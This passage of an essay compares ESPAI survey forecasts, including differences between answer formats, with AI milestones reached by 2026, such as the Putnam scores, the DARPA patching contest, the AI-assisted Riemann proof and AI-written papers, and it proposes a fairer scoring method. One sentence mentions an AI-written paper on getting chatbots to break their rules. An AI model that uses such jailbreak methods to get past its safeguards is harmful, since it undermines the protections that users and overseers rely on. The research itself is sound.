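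Even a clear difference between the groups would be a poor guide to any one person's answer. Suppose insiders' predicted waits were typically half as long as academics', and answers within each group varied as much as the 2023 answers for all tasks. A randomly chosen insider would still give a longer wait than a randomly chosen academic about 30% of the time.

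## Which wordings have come closest to what has happened?

By December 2026, a little over three years after the last published ESPAI round, AI had clearly reached at least three of the survey's milestones. Two others, solving a famous problem in mathematics and producing a publishable machine learning paper, count as reached only if the wording allows some human help. Respondents who gave years have come closer to these events than those who gave probabilities, because their dates were earlier. This is weak evidence in favor of asking for years, since three years is long enough to show that a forecast was too late but rarely long enough to show that one was too early.

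For single tasks, Grace and colleagues print only dates that combine the two formats.

| Milestone | 50% year | What has happened | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | 2028 or earlier | AI agents passed the human baseline on a set of research problems that includes fine-tuning | Yes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | By 2033 | A model outscored the top student | Yes |
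| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used software | By 2033 | Systems did so unaided in a 2025 contest | Yes |
| Study a research question and write the paper | 2042 | AI-written papers passed peer review in 2025 | With some human help |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2050 | A mathematician and an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis | Depends on the problem and the help |

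Because "feasible" means within a year's work for a top lab, a public success shows only that AI had met the milestone by that date, and it may have done so much earlier. The survey team also kept all the tasks from 2016 on the list, whether or not it thought AI could already do them.

### Three milestones that are easy to judge

Any improvement on a test chosen in advance would satisfy the fine-tuning task. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems from METR, includes fine-tuning GPT-2, an old open model. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied, and 1 matches human experts. According to Epoch AI, the best AI system averaged 0.61 at the end of 2024, and a later one reached 1.13 on five of the seven problems. RE-Bench supplies starting code along with a description, and ESPAI's wording does not mention starting code, but a top lab could surely have removed the need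 for it within a year.

The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, and the milestone is to perform as well as the best of them. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the top student scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the model might have learned from published solutions. But the research mathematics that AI did in 2026 makes it hard to doubt that AI can perform at this level.

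The security milestone requires a machine to find and patch a flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users, with no human input after a one-sentence description. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The teams could not intervene during the scored round. Besides flaws that the organisers had planted, their systems found 18 real ones in open-source software and supplied patches for 11. The teams spent about two years building the systems, which the milestone allows because it restricts only help with the task.

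### A famous problem in mathematics

In the mathematics question, a machine receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems and must "solve one without more input from humans". The surveyed researchers predicted this would take 27 years, the longest of the 39 tasks.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the survey question names as examples. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day by running it through several proof-checkers.

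A problem of the kind in the question was therefore solved 24 years before the forecast reached even odds. Whether the proof meets the milestone depends on the words "without more input from humans". Alpöge's announcement, quoted in Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), described a proof discovered "working with Claude". In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he started in an easier area of mathematics, then steered the work towards one where he thought he could combine two ideas. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end of the proof. Choosing where to look is a large part of research mathematics, so on a literal reading this proof doesn't meet the milestone, however much of the remaining work Claude did.

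Anyone scoring the forecast from headlines could easily miss this. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits AI, while Williams's headline credits the mathematician.

The lack of a readable proof matters less, because the survey question requires a solution but doesn't require anyone to understand it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce a readable proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

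Other results from 2026 involved much less help. Liam Price gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt and got a proof of one of the problems collected by the mathematician Paul Erdős. heise online's *Creative solution* reports that he didn't know which problem he had solved. He can't have steered the mathematics. According to Physics World, mathematicians had worked on the problem for 60 years, and the model's proof took less than a page and used an approach they had not tried. But there are more than a thousand Erdős problems, and they vary widely in difficulty, so a strict judge could say this one isn't in the same class as the Riemann hypothesis.

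The cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks open for more than 50 years, is a stronger case. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved it, and Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* says that all it took was telling the model not to give up. Anthropic gives a fuller account of a similar episode from August 2026, when an unreleased version of Claude improved a known bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked the model to attempt the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When he asked again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which checked each other's work. His messages along the way were mostly variations on "keep going".

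The message "keep going" is literally human input, but it contains no mathematics, and a programmer could make a computer send it every hour. Since the survey asks what a top lab could build within a year, help that a lab could easily automate shouldn't count against the machine. Alpöge's guidance is different, because replacing it would take a system that chooses promising settings for itself.

The survey's chart of results adds to the uncertainty by labelling the milestone "Millennium Prize". The full question gives the Millennium Prize problems only as examples of long-standing problems, and the machine has to solve just one from the list. Respondents saw the full question, and by that wording AI very probably reached the milestone in 2026, with the cycle double cover conjecture as the best evidence. The Riemann proof isn't enough to meet the chart's label, but OpenAI's September solution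 to another Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, would be enough if the model found it without mathematical guidance.

The milestone for publishable theorems, forecast at even odds by 2045, is harder to reach because AI must think of the theorems itself and prove them "routinely". A few spectacular proofs don't show that AI can do this routinely, since nobody sees the failures. First Proof, a test made of unpublished research problems, fixes the problems in advance and bars human mathematical help. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best model scored 6 out of 10. That was in June 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs and before AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) dates to 1939. A current model might do much better, but First Proof doesn't test whether AI can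 think of theorems itself, because the organisers supply the statements to prove.

### A paper that reviewers accept

The paper milestone, which asks for work that a leading machine learning conference could accept, raises the same difficulty about human help.

In March 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported that a paper by its system The AI Scientist-v2 had passed peer review for a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations. ESPAI surveys researchers who publish at this conference, among others. The system proposed the hypothesis, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People chose the broad topic and picked three of the system's papers to submit, and reviewers accepted one. Sakana withdrew that paper before publication, as agreed with the organisers. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, and Sakana's own staff judged that none of the three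 papers would have been good enough for the main conference.

Two months later the start-up Intology announced that the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics had accepted a paper by its system Zochi on getting chatbots to break their rules. The conference is a leading venue for language research, though one could still quibble over whether it counts as a machine learning conference. The company says people helped with things like figures and formatting.

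A lab could automate figure drawing within a year, so help with figures is like Sumner's encouragement. Picking the best papers from a larger batch matters more, because a system that writes one acceptable paper in twenty needs someone who can tell which one it is. Reviewers also often disagree, so a single acceptance is a noisy measure of quality.

Since then, agents have done longer stretches of research alone. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent rewrote the code of another for eight days without human intervention. Seven of its 99 proposed rewrites raised the score on hidden tests. On four outside benchmarks, the best of the resulting agents matched or beat one that engineers had developed over two years. Improving a research agent is harder than many publishable studies, so in difficulty this goes beyond ESPAI's milestone.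 It still falls short of the milestone in autonomy, because the researchers fixed the tasks, the budget and the measure of success, and the agent did not have to interpret the results or write them up.

These cases suggest that a top lab could probably have built a system to meet the paper milestone by 2026, about 16 years before the forecast's 50% date. Neither of the 2025 papers strictly meets the milestone's wording.

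### Which answer format was nearer?

Grace and colleagues wrote in their preprint that they did not know which format was more accurate. Their anonymised data would allow anyone to work out separate dates for each task. A rough idea comes from the all-tasks question, where the wait was 17 years among people who supplied years, 34 among those who supplied probabilities and 24 for both combined. If the same ratios held for the two hardest milestones in the table, the dates would be:

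| Milestone | Supplying years | Supplying probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning paper | about 2037 | about 2050 |
| Long-standing mathematical problem | about 2042 | about 2061 |

If AI reached these milestones in 2026, the forecasts from both formats were far too late. The people who supplied years missed by 11 and 16 years, which was 13 and 19 years closer than the other format.

For the Putnam and the security flaw, both formats probably also gave dates that were too late, though by less. The fine-tuning forecast doesn't show which format was closer. Its combined date is no later than 2028, and a top lab may have been able to build a system that could do this task on the day of the survey.

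### Why an early score is lopsided

Under these assumptions, the date from people who supplied probabilities would have been closer for the mathematical problem only if AI had solved it after about 2051. Any earlier solution favours the other format, so comparing dates in 2026 only for milestones that AI has reached decides the result in advance.

The printed periods make this worse. A respondent who saw 10, 20 and 50 years gave no probability for any date before October 2033. If AI reaches a milestone in 2026, all three of her answers can be scored at once, and any low probability counts against her. If AI hasn't reached it by then, none of them can be scored until October 2033. People who supplied years are also hard to prove wrong. In the figures Adamczewski tabulates for all tasks, even a respondent at the 15th percentile, earlier than most, gave 15 years for a 90% chance, so nobody could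 call that forecast badly wrong before 2038.

A fairer method asks how probable each forecast made what has happened so far, including the things that haven't happened. Suppose that a milestone has the same chance of arriving every year. With a median wait of m years, the probability of arrival within t years is:

P = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

A milestone has a 10.4% chance of arriving within three years if the forecast wait is 19 years, and a 5.3% chance if it is 38 years. An arrival in that time therefore favours the earlier forecast by a factor of about two. The chances of no arrival are 89.6% and 94.7%, so a milestone that is still outstanding favours the later forecast by a factor of only 1.06. About 12 outstanding milestones would cancel out one early arrival.

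That arithmetic is fair as long as someone counts the 12. A proper test would score all 39 tasks, including those where nothing has changed. It would also have to allow for milestones that are reached together. Progress in mathematical reasoning helps with the Putnam, the theorems and the unsolved problem, so reaching all three early is weaker evidence than three independent successes.

The 2016 forecasts can be checked over a longer period, and their record is more mixed. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* judged which milestones AI had reached by February 2023. AI had moved faster than respondents expected in generating text and writing code, but slower in playing games and in robotics. The scoring used only answers from people who gave years, so it can't show which question format was more accurate. Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates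 for 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey and earlier dates for three, which also suggests that many of the 2016 dates were too early.

### The questions about whole jobs

Events so far don't show which wording worked better for the all-occupations or AI-researcher questions. Machines can't yet do every job, or an AI researcher's whole job, better and more cheaply than people, but hardly any respondent expected them to by now. In 2016, respondents asked for the chance within ten years, a period that ended in 2026, gave a median of 0% for automating the AI researcher and 1% for all tasks. Those asked for years gave a median of 25 years until a 10% chance of automating the AI researcher and 15 years for all tasks. Both sets of answers are consistent with what has happened so far.

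What has happened so far also gives little reason to prefer either the 2047 date for all tasks or the 2116 date for all occupations. The tasks forecast gave no more than about a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2026. Even if the occupations forecast had given no chance at all, the fact that neither has arrived would favour it by a factor of only about 1.1 (1/0.9).

The mathematical result bears on these questions indirectly. Respondents' date for the unsolved problem was three years later than their date for all tasks, so they evidently thought it was close to the limit of what machines could do. Many also named a job in the group that includes mathematicians as one of the last to be automated. They were wrong about the problem, and may be wrong about how hard the research part of their own job is for a machine. But the date for a whole job depends on its slowest part. In the Riemann proof,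 for example, Claude supplied a decisive idea, but a mathematician decided where to look. Proofs are also easier for machines because software can check them, whereas no program can check whether a research direction was worth three years of a lab's time.

Forecasts of benchmarks don't help much with the long-run dates either. The median forecasts of the 421 participants in the 2025 AI Digest survey for the end of that year were close to the actual scores: 1.1 for RE-Bench, where the result was 1.13, and 40% for a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it was 40.7%. Yet Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later. It also warned that RE-Bench's problems are much tidier than real AI research, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, so a machine can pass the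 human baseline without being able to do the researcher's job.
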